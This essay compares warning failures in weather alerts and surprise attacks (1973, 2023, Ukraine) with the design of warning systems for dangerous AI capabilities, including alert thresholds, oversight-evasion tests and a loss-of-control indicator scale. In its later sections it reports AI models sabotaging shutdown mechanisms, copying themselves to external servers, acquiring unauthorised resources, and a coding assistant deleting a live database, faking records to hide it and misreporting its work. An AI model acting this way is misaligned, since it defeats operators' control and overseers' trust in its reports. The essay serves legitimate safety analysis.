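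People can also mistake luck for safety. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants to judge the manager of a space mission. A manager whose mission had escaped disaster by chance got about as much credit as one whose mission had gone smoothly. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew that earlier drives through such weather had caused no harm were more willing to take the risk. In later work with Cronin (2012), they found that people tend to relax if they see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, but tend to take more care if they see it as one that almost happened.

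People can easily confuse a near miss with a false alarm. A tornado warning is a false alarm when the storm produces no tornado. If a tornado passes two miles from a house, the warning was right, but the family inside may remember only that they stayed upstairs and were fine. When Lim and colleagues asked people why they hadn't acted on an alert, 868 said previous experience indicated they weren't in danger, while 459 said they didn't believe the alert was accurate. These answers suggest that feeling safe because they came through earlier events unharmed may matter more to people's decisions than their opinion of the forecaster. If so, describing how close the last event came would do more good than reducing false alarms.

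### Whether stated probabilities help

Roulston and Smith suggested responding to the cry-wolf effect by either warning less often or stating probabilities and letting people decide. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) compared the two. Participants used a temperature forecast and a decision aid to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so the cost-loss rule was to salt whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. Depending on the group, the aid recommended salting when that chance reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Some participants also saw the probability of a freeze.

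Raising the aid's threshold from 20% to 40% reduced the share of its alarms that were false only from 64% to 53%, while the number of freezes it missed rose from 2 to 11 out of 18. Participants with the least cautious aid said they trusted the forecasts more, but they followed its advice less closely than participants with the 20% and 30% aids. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, and lowering the rate slightly from the 20% aid's level made no significant difference. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% saved about $7 a night on average, while adding the probability to the advice saved about $50 and also improved compliance. Participants who received the advice alone did worse than someone who salted every night would have.

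The experiment covers a narrow range of false alarm rates. Even the aid with the fewest false alarms was wrong more than half the time when it recommended salting, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a forecaster cut false alarms from 90% to 10%. It does show that raising the warning threshold slightly does little to increase trust and can cause many more missed events.

Bolton and Katok found a similar benefit from probabilities, though not in every case. In the version of their game where precautions were expensive, students usually took the risk. When the forecast justified paying for the precaution, they followed a bare recommendation in 62% of decisions, a stated probability in 88%, and the two together in 82%. When the forecast supported taking the risk, they followed recommendations slightly more often than probabilities (86% against 81%). A recommendation alone seems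 to be enough when it matches what people would do anyway, but they seem to want the odds before they change course.

In a second experiment, with 118 students, Bolton and Katok told some of them exactly how they had derived the recommendation from the cost and the chance of a loss. The explanation made little difference, but showing students the probability made them more likely to take the precaution when the forecast called for it, as in the first experiment.

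### What carries over to AI

These experiments and surveys mostly concern individuals facing familiar hazards who soon learn whether the danger was real. A household knows by the next morning whether the tornado came, but an alarm about an AI model may stay unresolved for years, or for good if the developer withholds the model. People who receive such alarms can't learn the true false-alarm rate from experience, so they will have to rely on impressions. The tornado surveys show that impressions can be far from the true rate even when the official record is complete.

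The effect of repeated false alarms also depends on who receives them. An evaluator inside an AI company can read the test results and repeat the test, so their position is closer to an air traffic controller's than to a householder's. They may be able to dismiss many weak alarms without missing the serious ones. A minister or a company's board usually gets a conclusion with little of the evidence behind it, so distrust of the source is a greater danger there. This is a reason to send them some of the test results along with the conclusion.

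AI warnings differ from tornado warnings most in the burden of responding. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters who are undecided about a tornado warning to issue it, which is sensible when a false alarm takes up half an hour of a family's time. Delaying an AI model can cost a company months of revenue and put it behind its rivals, and people may not feel the relief that follows a false tornado warning. Field studies of minor precautions could therefore understate the resentment an AI false alarm would cause. For the same reason, a warner has more to gain from first proposing a minor response, such as a second test or a short delay, than from demanding a major one each time.

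The evidence on probabilities probably applies in part to AI warnings. Developers usually release their models, so heeding a warning means departing from the default. In Bolton and Katok's game, recommendations without probabilities did worst when they called for such a departure. But the students in that game saw correct probabilities and could compare them with outcomes over 100 rounds. Evaluators have no comparable record for rare AI dangers, and a figure such as 8% may suggest more precision than the evidence allows. Evaluators could instead give a range and list the observations that would raise or lower it. These experiments didn't test whether people trust a rough range as much as an exact figure.

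## Why were repeated warnings discounted before past surprise attacks?

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Israel's leaders learned before dawn that an attack was coming that day, but they had been hearing since 1971 that Egypt might go to war. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*, 2,688 Israeli soldiers were killed. Israel has since opened many of its records, so historians can follow the warnings from meeting to meeting, but they still disagree about why the warnings had so little effect.

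### A theory and a promise

Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967. It kept a small regular army and relied on reservists, who needed time to leave their jobs and reach the front. *Surprise Attack*, a study by an Israeli colonel (Chorev, 1996), reports that the army's plans assumed more than 48 hours' warning. The head of military intelligence, General Eli Zeira, had promised the general staff enough notice for an orderly call-up. The official Agranat Commission (1974) found no grounds for such an absolute promise. Because the army relied on Zeira's promise, nobody had drawn up a detailed plan for the regular troops to hold both fronts alone.

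Zeira's analysts believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had the air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse its airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. Israelis later called this theory "the conception". It was reasonable after 1967, when Israel's air force had destroyed much of Egypt's on the ground, and it gave the analysts a clear indicator to watch, the arrival of long-range aircraft.

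The Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, was planning a smaller war that didn't require the aircraft the analysts were waiting to see. His army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles. Brookings' *The fog of certainty*, a commentary on the intelligence failure, explains that holding territory for even a few days might lead the superpowers to force both sides to negotiate.

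### Alarms that came to nothing

Sadat had proclaimed 1971 the "year of decision" between war and peace, but nothing had happened by the end of the year (Kipnis, 2023). In November 1972 Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, passed on reports that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes the meetings that followed. Zeira put the chance of an attempted canal crossing at "close to zero". The head of Mossad, Zvi Zamir, doubted this assessment but also expected only local clashes. Prime Minister Golda Meir said of a war, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might". Over the next few weeks, news arrived that Sadat had dropped the plan for the moment.

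In April 1973 new reports pointed to an attack in May. According to minutes quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making*, Zeira told ministers about the reports on 24 April but said Egypt was unlikely to open fire because it knew it could not win. Shalom (2024) quotes him as calling the likelihood "very small". The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, still moved to prepare the army for war, in an alert known as Blue-White, but no attack came in May.

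In the usual account, Egypt and Syria were about to attack in the spring of 1973, and Israel deterred them with measures that included calling up some of its reserves. The historian Yoav Gelber rejects this account in *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013). Citing minutes from the time, he argues that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent, that their preparations were for the medium and long term, and that the reservists came for an Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. He also uses Egyptian memoirs to argue that no attack was due in May.

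The disagreement over why the reservists were called up affects how much of the leaders' hesitation in October the alert can explain. Calling up reservists is expensive because it takes them away from civilian work. If the government did so because of a warning and no attack followed, its leaders had a reason to hesitate the next time. If the reservists came for a parade, responding to the warning cost much less, and that expense can explain little of the later hesitation.

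On either account, Zeira had been calm and no attack had come. This was weak evidence of skill, even though it made him look right, because an analyst who answered "low probability" to every report without reading any of them would have had the same record. The lack of an attack in May was also poor support for his theory that Egypt was waiting for aircraft, since Egypt would not have attacked then either if it was still preparing a limited crossing.

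According to Gelber, Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft arrived in Egypt in April, which met the theory's condition for war. He says Israel's leaders recognised this, discussed it thoroughly and directed the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer. They had taken the spring warning seriously and set nearly the right date, but the directive had little effect when the time came. In Washington, Roger Merrick, a junior State Department analyst, had come equally close. The Jerusalem Post's *Golda's meltdown* reports that in May he put the chance of war within six months at better than even, unless the United States produced a credible peace initiative.

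### The last week

Egypt had held exercises near the Suez Canal every year since the late 1960s. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, describes them as a deliberate effort to accustom Israeli analysts to seeing troops arrive and leave. About a week before the 1973 war, Egypt announced it was mobilising reservists for another exercise. On 4 October it said it had released 20,000 of them, as if the exercise were ending. The Jerusalem Post's *Facing apocalypse* reports that some of the Israeli reservists stationed along the canal had brought fishing rods, and that headquarters told the troops the Egyptians were only exercising.

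But some of the signs were new. The Agranat Commission found that the Egyptian and Syrian deployments were unprecedented in their size and in how they faced the front lines. Israel also learned that the Soviet Union was hurriedly flying its advisers' families out of Syria. Zeira told the general staff that he did not know why 11 Soviet transport planes had landed in Egypt and Syria, according to minutes reported by Israel National News. Transcripts in The Times of Israel's *Mossad head warned* show that on 5 October generals noted that both armies could attack at very short notice, but Zeira rated the odds of a coordinated attack "lower than low". The OSD Historical Office's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* records that American agencies had also assured Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that no attack was coming.

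That day Zeira's directorate circulated a review that listed many signs of preparation for war but, in its fortieth paragraph, rated the probability of an attack as low. Five of the directorate's six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but none of the politicians and generals who received the review knew this.

Israel also had secret listening devices on the Egyptian side of the canal. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* reports that Zeira refused to activate them and let his superiors believe that they were working and had picked up nothing. The political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph argues that faith in this technology misled Israel's leaders, according to a summary in The Wilson Quarterly (2014). In the terms of automation research, their mistake was one of reliance, because they were reassured by the devices' silence without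 knowing that the devices were off.

Amos Gilboa, who later headed the directorate's research division, sees no particular lesson for intelligence in the devices. In *Crucial Warning Goes Unheeded*, he gives more weight to a very rare kind of warning that arrived 22 hours before the war. It had no effect, which he blames on an entrenched theory and the lack of close discussion between the head of intelligence and the chief of staff.

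On 5 October Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines, but he did not call up the reserves. Shmuel Even, in INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, credits him with a clear approach to managing risk but finds that he and Dayan misjudged how hard it would be for the regular army to hold out until the reserves arrived. According to Ynetnews, Elazar later testified that he had thought war unlikely but more likely than at any time since 1967. He also said that in the army "slim chances" meant that something would not happen. The phrase may therefore have hidden whether the chance was 2% or 20%, a difference that could easily have changed the decision.

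Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* describes the final hours before the war. At 3:50 a.m. on 6 October, Meir's military secretary woke her with news from Zamir, who had gone to London to meet Ashraf Marwan, a highly placed Egyptian source. Marwan put the chance of an attack that evening at 99%, allowing 1% for Sadat to change his mind. Four hours later Israel's leaders were still arguing about how to respond. Elazar wanted an extensive call-up, Dayan wanted a partial one, and Meir sided with Elazar. She decided against striking first from the air because Israel would need American help and had to avoid looking like the aggressor. She and her ministers expected the attack at about 6 p.m., but it began at about 2 p.m.

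### How far the earlier alarms explain the surprise

The Agranat Commission blamed the 1973 intelligence failure on the analysts' rigid adherence to their theory, Zeira's promise of advance notice and the misreading of reports in the final days. It didn't list a cry-wolf effect, in which earlier alarms had made the government weary of warnings. Those alarms probably mattered mostly because each one that came to nothing seemed to confirm the theory and made the analysts who had stayed calm more credible.

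*Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, an essay in The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, argues that analysts always have to choose a working assumption, and that a wrong choice doesn't prove dogmatism. Brookings also accepts that analysts need preconceptions, citing General Aharon Yariv, who headed military intelligence in 1967. Yariv believed that Egypt was too busy with a war in Yemen to attack Israel, but he had kept an alternative in mind and changed his assessment within days when he saw how Egypt had deployed its air force. The essay's defence of Zeira's analysts is weaker if Gelber is right about the aircraft, because the evidence their own theory required had already arrived.

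If Egypt masses troops for exercises every autumn whether or not it intends to attack, the massing has a likelihood ratio of 1, and analysts are right to ignore it. Their mistake was to also discount signs that had not appeared in earlier exercises. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of war that week was 5% before considering those signs, and that together they were ten times as likely before an attack as during an exercise. The odds would rise from 1:19 to 10:19, a probability of about 34%. A call-up that cost a tenth of the loss it prevented would then have been easy to justify.

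Egypt's long run of harmless exercises also did little to show whether it was peaceful or preparing a surprise attack, because an enemy who plans to attack under cover of an exercise has to hold some harmless ones first.

The Agranat Commission reached a similar judgement about the response, though it used no such figures. It held that Elazar should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of the week and an extensive one by the morning of 5 October, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. Chorev argues that Israel's leaders were also confident they could absorb an attack without excessive losses, which gave them another reason to wait. Someone who underestimates the losses from an attack will require too high a probability of one before acting, even if they estimate that probability perfectly.

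People in the directorate who disagreed with its assessment had few ways to make their views known outside it. The directorate was the only body that evaluated intelligence for the cabinet and the chief of staff, so they had no other assessment to compare with its own. The commission described Zeira as exceptionally able, very self-confident and inclined to act as the final arbiter on intelligence. His head of research, Arie Shalev, testified that he had been willing to reassess the theory, but the commission found that his department's evaluations never departed from it.

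The participants' accounts need careful reading because they had reputations to defend. The Jerusalem Post reports a letter in which Shalev told the commission that Zeira had ordered a delay in circulating dramatic intelligence from the night before the war. Forty years later, Zeira said Dayan had known that war was highly probable, and called it a riddle that nobody had mobilised the necessary reserves (quoted in Defense News' *40 Years Later*). No one disputes, however, that Zeira kept his authority after the spring, and people seem to have gone on believing him because he had been calm then.

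### 7 October 2023

Fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur attack, the Palestinian armed group Hamas fired thousands of missiles from Gaza, broke through the border barrier and took hostages in Israel. Israeli intelligence had obtained a plan for such an attack, called Jericho Wall, more than a year earlier. Copple reports that officials dismissed it as "aspirational" because they thought it was beyond Hamas's abilities and expected Hamas to be deterred by fear of Israel's response. As in 1973, analysts had judged what the enemy would do by what they themselves considered sensible.

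In *Early Warning Revisited*, Shapira (2025) argues that the failure began long before that night. Neither intelligence officers nor commanders had noticed that their assumptions about deterrence and defence no longer held. He draws on a distinction between situational surprise, in which the victim misjudges when or where something will happen, and fundamental surprise, in which the victim's picture of the world proves wrong. More reports about times and places would do little to prevent fundamental surprise, since analysts would fit them into the same picture.

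In the early hours of 7 October, officers still thought an attack unlikely because they believed Hamas was deterred. Barnea (2025), in *Strategic Surprise*, argues that they considered only the probability of an attack and not how severe an unexpected one would be. He thinks the severity alone should have led them to go on alert at dawn and send more forces. He also presents a harsher argument, that they underestimated the damage as well. If so, weighing probability against impact would not have helped, because their estimate of the impact would have been wrong.

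If the signs seen that night had also appeared on earlier nights without an attack, the officers would have been right to give each sign little weight, just as Egypt's routine exercises deserved little weight. But an alert for a few hours along one border is a much smaller burden than the mobilisation that Israel's leaders debated in 1973, so even a few percent chance of an attack could justify one.

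### Signals, noise and the wish for certainty

Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor made the idea of noise central to the study of surprise. A signal is evidence that points to the real danger, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. As Barnea summarises her argument, the United States lacked concrete warnings and failed to separate the signals from the noise.

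Copple's account of Pearl Harbor describes two signals that Americans misread. As the Japanese fleet sailed towards Hawaii in radio silence, stations on land transmitted false traffic, and an American intelligence officer took the carriers' silence to mean that they were still in home waters. Just after seven on the morning of the attack, radar operators on Oahu reported a group of approaching aircraft, and the duty officer told them it was a flight of American bombers. Both mistakes are easy to see now that we know which evidence mattered.

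Barnea notes that later research on the German invasion of the Soviet Union, the Chinese attack in Korea and the 1973 war found that reliable warnings had existed but people had misinterpreted them. This weakens the view that noise was the main problem, although interpretation also affects what counts as noise. For example, Zeira's analysts could class an unprecedented deployment as one more exercise because their theory led them to expect one.

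The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 and 1980 that surprise attacks often succeed despite warning, and that attempts to prevent them create problems of their own. Shapira groups Betts's 1978 work with that of scholars who consider such failures inevitable because analysts cannot escape their cognitive biases. Israel's experience after the 1973 war supports Betts's point about prevention. When Egypt's President Sadat flew to Israel in 1977 to open peace talks, Israeli military intelligence still thought the visit might be a deception. Amos Yadlin, who later headed military intelligence, said in 2013 that the trauma of the war had left its analysts hesitant and so focused on warning of war that they neglected other work.

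A country could also protect itself by depending less on warning. The historian Azar Gat claims that every state attempt at strategic surprise in the twentieth century succeeded, and he wants Israel to keep a larger standing army. Barnea, replying to Gat's article, objects that this would take money from economic growth and civilian welfare. As evidence that warning can work, he notes that Mossad warned a year ahead that the Shah of Iran would fall in 1979, and Israel stockpiled oil. It may have helped that stockpiling was cheap and would have been useful even if the Shah had stayed in power.

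Copple criticises planners. She describes a meeting at which American officers argued for more than 90 minutes about what "unambiguous warning" meant and disagreed more at the end than at the start. She advises planners to assume that they will never receive such a warning and to act on ambiguous evidence of an adversary's posture and readiness. This advice would have helped Israel in October 1973, when its plans depended on a clear signal 48 hours before an attack. However, an adversary who knows that troop movements trigger an expensive response can trigger it every year until the defender can no longer afford it. Copple says little about how often a state should pay for such responses. The partial mobilisation that the Agranat Commission recommended would be easier to repeat than a full one.

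### The warning before Russia invaded Ukraine

In spring 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine but did not invade. When it massed them again later that year, American and British intelligence warned their governments roughly three months before the invasion of February 2022, and the United States made much of the warning public. Copple lists three signs: Russian statements about wanting Ukrainian territory, large troop movements towards the border and, in the last days, field hospitals nearby. The troop movements alone would have been weak evidence, since a similar buildup had recently ended without an invasion.

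The troops were in plain view and an ally was explaining what they were for, so noise is a poor explanation for the disbelief in France and Germany. The memory of the intelligence failure over Iraq made the build-up easier to dismiss, and the quiet end to the previous one may have done so too. Betts's argument that warning doesn't guarantee a response fits this case well. It also fits Ukraine's government, whose leader, according to Barnea, disregarded an American and British warning that included the planned date of the invasion.

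American analysts had seen the same false start in 2021 and had the same human limitations, but they got the answer right, so the case doesn't support the stronger claim that intelligence must fail. They had learned of a planned date, which is a different kind of evidence from another column of tanks, so they could change their assessment without deciding that the 2021 alarm had been sound.

Copple's advice fits the American conduct best, since the United States acted before anyone could be certain. But publishing a warning is much easier than mobilising an army, so the case doesn't show that a government would act as readily if the action were more demanding. The warning also didn't stop the invasion. If President Putin had called it off in the final week, the warning would have looked like a false alarm.

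### Where the comparison with AI fails

Sadat could choose when to attack, and he could rehearse in public until the rehearsals no longer alarmed anyone. A gain in an AI model's abilities need not involve an enemy who chooses the moment. Developers decide when to train and release a model, but they usually have reasons to find out what it can do. Evaluators can therefore learn more from harmless models that set off an alarm than Israeli analysts could learn from harmless exercises. If ten harmless models set off an alarm, that is evidence that the test gives too many false alarms, at least for models of similar ability, because nobody staged the results to make the evaluators complacent.

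Deception could still occur in other ways. People who want to misuse a model can choose when to do so. If a model behaved differently when it detected a test, evaluators would face some of the same problems as analysts watching an adversary.

If a developer keeps a model, evaluators can also check an alarm afterwards by testing the model again months later, with better tools and more time. They can use the new results to judge whether someone was right to dismiss the alarm, since the absence of a disaster doesn't prove it. Historians can't do this for the alarm of May 1973. They still dispute whether Egypt meant to attack, and no one can go back and measure Sadat's intentions.

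However, the organisational causes of the 1973 failure don't depend on an enemy. A company can hold a fixed theory of how AI progresses, regret an expensive delay that proved unnecessary, and trust the adviser who had said it would be. If its board receives a single summary from one evaluation team, the directors may not learn that most of the team disagreed with the summary, just as Israel's ministers did not learn what five of the six senior analysts thought.

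## How are warning systems for dangerous AI capabilities designed?

Two kinds of warning system are in use. AI developers test their own models to find dangerous abilities before anybody uses them, and raise an internal alert when a model gets close to one. Outside analysts, borrowing from military intelligence, keep a list of worrying behaviours and note each time someone reports one, so the list mostly records what models have already done.

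### Google DeepMind's ladder of tests

Google DeepMind published its first set of safety rules for advanced models in May 2024 and has revised them three times. The latest version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), centers on capability thresholds called critical capability levels. To set one, staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum capabilities it would need. There are critical levels for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, for large-scale manipulation and for AI research. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels, one for CBRN weapons and one for a model's ability to understand its own situation and evade oversight.

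Before a new frontier model's first external release, the company runs "early warning evaluations". Testers give the model the tools and computing time that a capable user might give it. Later versions of the same model get a lighter check, and the company runs the full tests only if that check finds a material gain in ability.

The company then compares the results with an alert threshold, set low enough to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is the safety buffer. In the earlier invented example, the buffer was 30 points, which is too small if one new model gains 35. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress becomes too fast for the buffer.

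To allow for a capability jump, the buffer between the alert threshold and the dangerous level of capability must equal the largest gain that could plausibly occur between two assessments. But widening the buffer lowers the alert threshold, which causes more false alarms.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of safeguards, such as better protection against theft of the model, training it to refuse dangerous requests, and monitoring its users. If staff can't rule out that the model has reached the critical level, they treat it as if it had. Before general release, a model at a critical level also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

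The response plan can also include moving the alert threshold, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This makes sense when the original threshold was too low, but the company making that judgment also wants to release the model.

Alert thresholds have also become harder for outsiders to check. In February 2025, Google DeepMind tied each alert threshold to a specific set of evaluations. Now a threshold may also draw on expert judgement and other sources of information. This should improve decisions, but outsiders can no longer tell from evaluation scores alone whether an alert should have gone off.

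### The alerts so far

The cyber alert has gone off for at least five models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' documents, adds Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a summary of test results that Google DeepMind published in August, reports the fifth. Google DeepMind concluded that none of the five had reached the critical level, and it released them all.

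In response to the alerts, Google DeepMind kept its cyber safeguards in place and released Gemini 3.7 Flash with updated ones. In May 2026, it judged Gemini 3.5 Flash too similar to Gemini 3.1 Pro to need the full set of tests. But the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) reports that the company ran extra cyber tests because earlier models in the series had set off the alert.

For about a year, each assessment that followed an alert has found that the critical level had not been reached. If an alert means that the level may be reached before the next assessment, these alerts may have been premature or false, and nobody can yet say which. Either way, an alert that goes off for every leading model has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it gives almost no information about the next model and works more like a standing instruction to keep the safeguards on.

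Reporting how far a model is from the critical level would be more informative than reporting only which thresholds it has crossed. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of the company's cyber test, but solved none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish. The first version can therefore measure almost no further improvement. On the second, one successor might solve no challenges and another might solve nine, and the company could report both as above the alert threshold and below the critical level. The summary for Gemini 3.7 Flash gives the cyber result in two sentences without a score and links to a separate report.

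The CBRN alert has switched on, off and on again. The first model to trigger it was Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) dates to 1 August 2025. The company could not at first rule out that this model had reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. In November, Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger the alert, although it did better than Deep Think on questions about laboratory biology and about as well on virology troubleshooting.

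Between the two assessments, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions of the critical levels. It now asked how much harm a model would add in the real world, whereas before it had looked mainly at what the model could do. This change makes sense because knowledge that a novice can't use in a laboratory does little damage. The company also considered early results from a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work.

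However, harm is much harder to estimate than ability, and Google DeepMind calls its own estimates highly uncertain. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, likewise says that thresholds based on risk measure the right thing but are difficult to apply reliably.

The company kept its CBRN safeguards when the alert lapsed, so the new definition had little immediate effect on safety. But it left a gap in the record of alerts, because nobody outside the company can tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have set off the old one. After revising a threshold, a company could prevent this gap with little extra work by reporting its next model's results against both the old and new versions.

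Gemini 3.7 Flash triggered the CBRN alert in August 2026. Some of the experts who tested it got accurate, usable information covering every stage of both scenarios they tried. Google DeepMind still placed the model below the critical level because average scores were modest and the model gave some details only when an expert steered it. That judgement is reasonable for a novice working alone, but the company defines the critical level in terms of attackers with low to medium resources, and a group with medium resources might well include someone with training.

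### Other developers and precursory capabilities

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing organisation METR, lists twelve developers with such policies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Capability thresholds are one element the policies share. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for each danger it tracks. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since replaced, Anthropic linked its thresholds to increasingly strict sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels.

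Developers' thresholds are most alike in biology. The Frontier Model Forum found that by May 2025 developers were converging on "non-expert uplift", the point at which a model gives untrained people the specialised knowledge and troubleshooting help they lack. Developers seem to agree less on cyberattacks. Every member of the forum names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says it can be challenging to set thresholds and decide which safeguards are sufficient. An alert may therefore mean quite different things at different companies.

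Evaluators can get earlier warning of a dangerous capability by testing for precursory capabilities, the abilities a model needs first. Google DeepMind uses this idea but not the term. It argues that a model could cause severe harm by sabotaging its developer's code, research or decisions only if it had basic awareness of its situation and could evade oversight as well as the best humans can. Gemini 3 Pro passed 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth. Gemini 3.7 Flash can correctly tell when it is being tested but can't get around the test's restrictions, so its situational awareness seems to be more advanced than its stealth.

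If a dangerous capability requires a certain precursory ability, a model without that ability can't be dangerous in that way. Finding the ability is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that every dangerous model has the ability and so do 40% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is then 2.5, and finding the ability raises a 1% chance of danger to about 2.5%. If there are two necessary abilities and 10% of harmless models have both, finding both raises the chance to about 9%. Tests for precursory capabilities are therefore more useful for ruling out danger than for confirming it, and finding several of these capabilities together is stronger evidence than finding one.

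The main risk of testing for an ability that seems necessary for harm is that it may be necessary only for the route the evaluators imagined, and a model might do damage without it. DeepSeek's R1 similarly surprised analysts who thought that AI progress always required better chips.

### A list of indicators for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) published its framework for monitoring loss of control in February 2026. It has seven indicators:

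- Scheming: covertly pursuing a different goal while appearing to comply.
- Manipulation: finding and exploiting people who are easy to influence.
- Deception: creating false beliefs, including by leaving things out.
- Self-preserving behaviour: resisting shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, tools or help beyond what the operator allowed.
- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing the wrong goal because it worked in training.
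- Model and behaviour drift: gradually losing safe behaviour after release.

Some of the evidence comes from controlled experiments. One program learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. When researchers moved the coin to the middle, the program ran past it to the end, because it had learned to go right rather than to collect coins. In an early experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced this behaviour but didn't eliminate it in every model.

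IST says that all seven indicators had already appeared by the time it published. If so, their presence alone can no longer signal a change, just as Egypt's yearly exercises could not. The evidence is weaker for unauthorised resource acquisition than for the other six. IST gives none of its eleven documented sets of observations that label, although one, in which models copied themselves to external servers, arguably qualifies.

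IST's warning levels depend on where indications occur, how many there are and how they combine, so that they are meant to capture more than whether an indication is present.

| Level | Main criteria, in brief |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings on the same indicator |
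| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; growing frequency or sophistication |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale |

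The world can't return to Level 0 unless IST adds a time limit, because the research findings will always exist. The higher levels have a more serious problem, because a single case from 2025 meets three of the four criteria in the table for Level 4. An AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion, and wrongly claimed that the data couldn't be restored. IST links this case to deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming, so it combines three indicators with concealment and measurable harm.

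It is unclear whether the case counts as Level 4, because IST separates that level's criteria with semicolons and a reader can't tell whether one is enough or all must hold. If all must hold, the case falls short because such incidents were not widespread. Level 3 is clearer, since IST joins its criteria with "and/or", and two indicators in the same system are enough. On that reading, the world was already at Level 3 or higher on the day IST published the scale. IST took no formal position on the current level.

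### The rating of August 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models went beyond their limits during cyber tests and acted on real systems. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), maps three incidents to the framework and rates them Level 2. IST found unauthorised resource acquisition in all three and goal misgeneralisation in the OpenAI incident. It also found deception and manipulation in the incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported, in which an agent invented online identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code.

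Two of the three incidents therefore show combinations of indicators that point to Level 3, and the British one qualifies for Level 4 if meeting one criterion is enough. The incidents also share a pattern across different deployments, which is another criterion for Level 3. IST explained the Level 2 rating by saying that incidents reach that level when they move from testing into production and converge on the same indicator. It did not explain why it set aside the criteria about combinations.

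Someone could argue for a lower rating, even Level 1, because the incidents began in tests, some with safeguards deliberately switched off. In the Institute for Security and Technology's interview *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), Ritika Verma, one of the framework's authors, says the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. This would keep the contained incidents below Level 4, but it doesn't explain why they were at Level 2. A careful reader could justify any level from 1 to 4.

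The scale combines into a single ranking several criteria that can conflict. An incident might involve many indicators but do little harm, and it may be unclear whether it happened in production. IST needs a rule for these cases, such as assigning the highest level for which any criterion is met or requiring a minimum number of criteria. It also needs to say whether a level describes a single incident or the state of the world, since an incident with three indicators could be alarming even when the general situation is not.

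IST may have had a sensible reason to rate the incidents below Level 4. A Level 4 rating for contained incidents would have left only one higher level for anything worse, and readers who saw no disaster follow might have taken the next Level 4 less seriously. But people who compare the rating with the published criteria will also learn to distrust the scale. Google DeepMind announced its new definitions before using them to switch off the CBRN alert. IST could likewise revise its criteria openly and rate the old incidents again.

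The August analysis showed that the indicator with the least support in February had since appeared in three incidents on real systems, involving models from two developers. A minister would have learned more from a short statement of that change than from "Level 2".

### What makes an indicator useful

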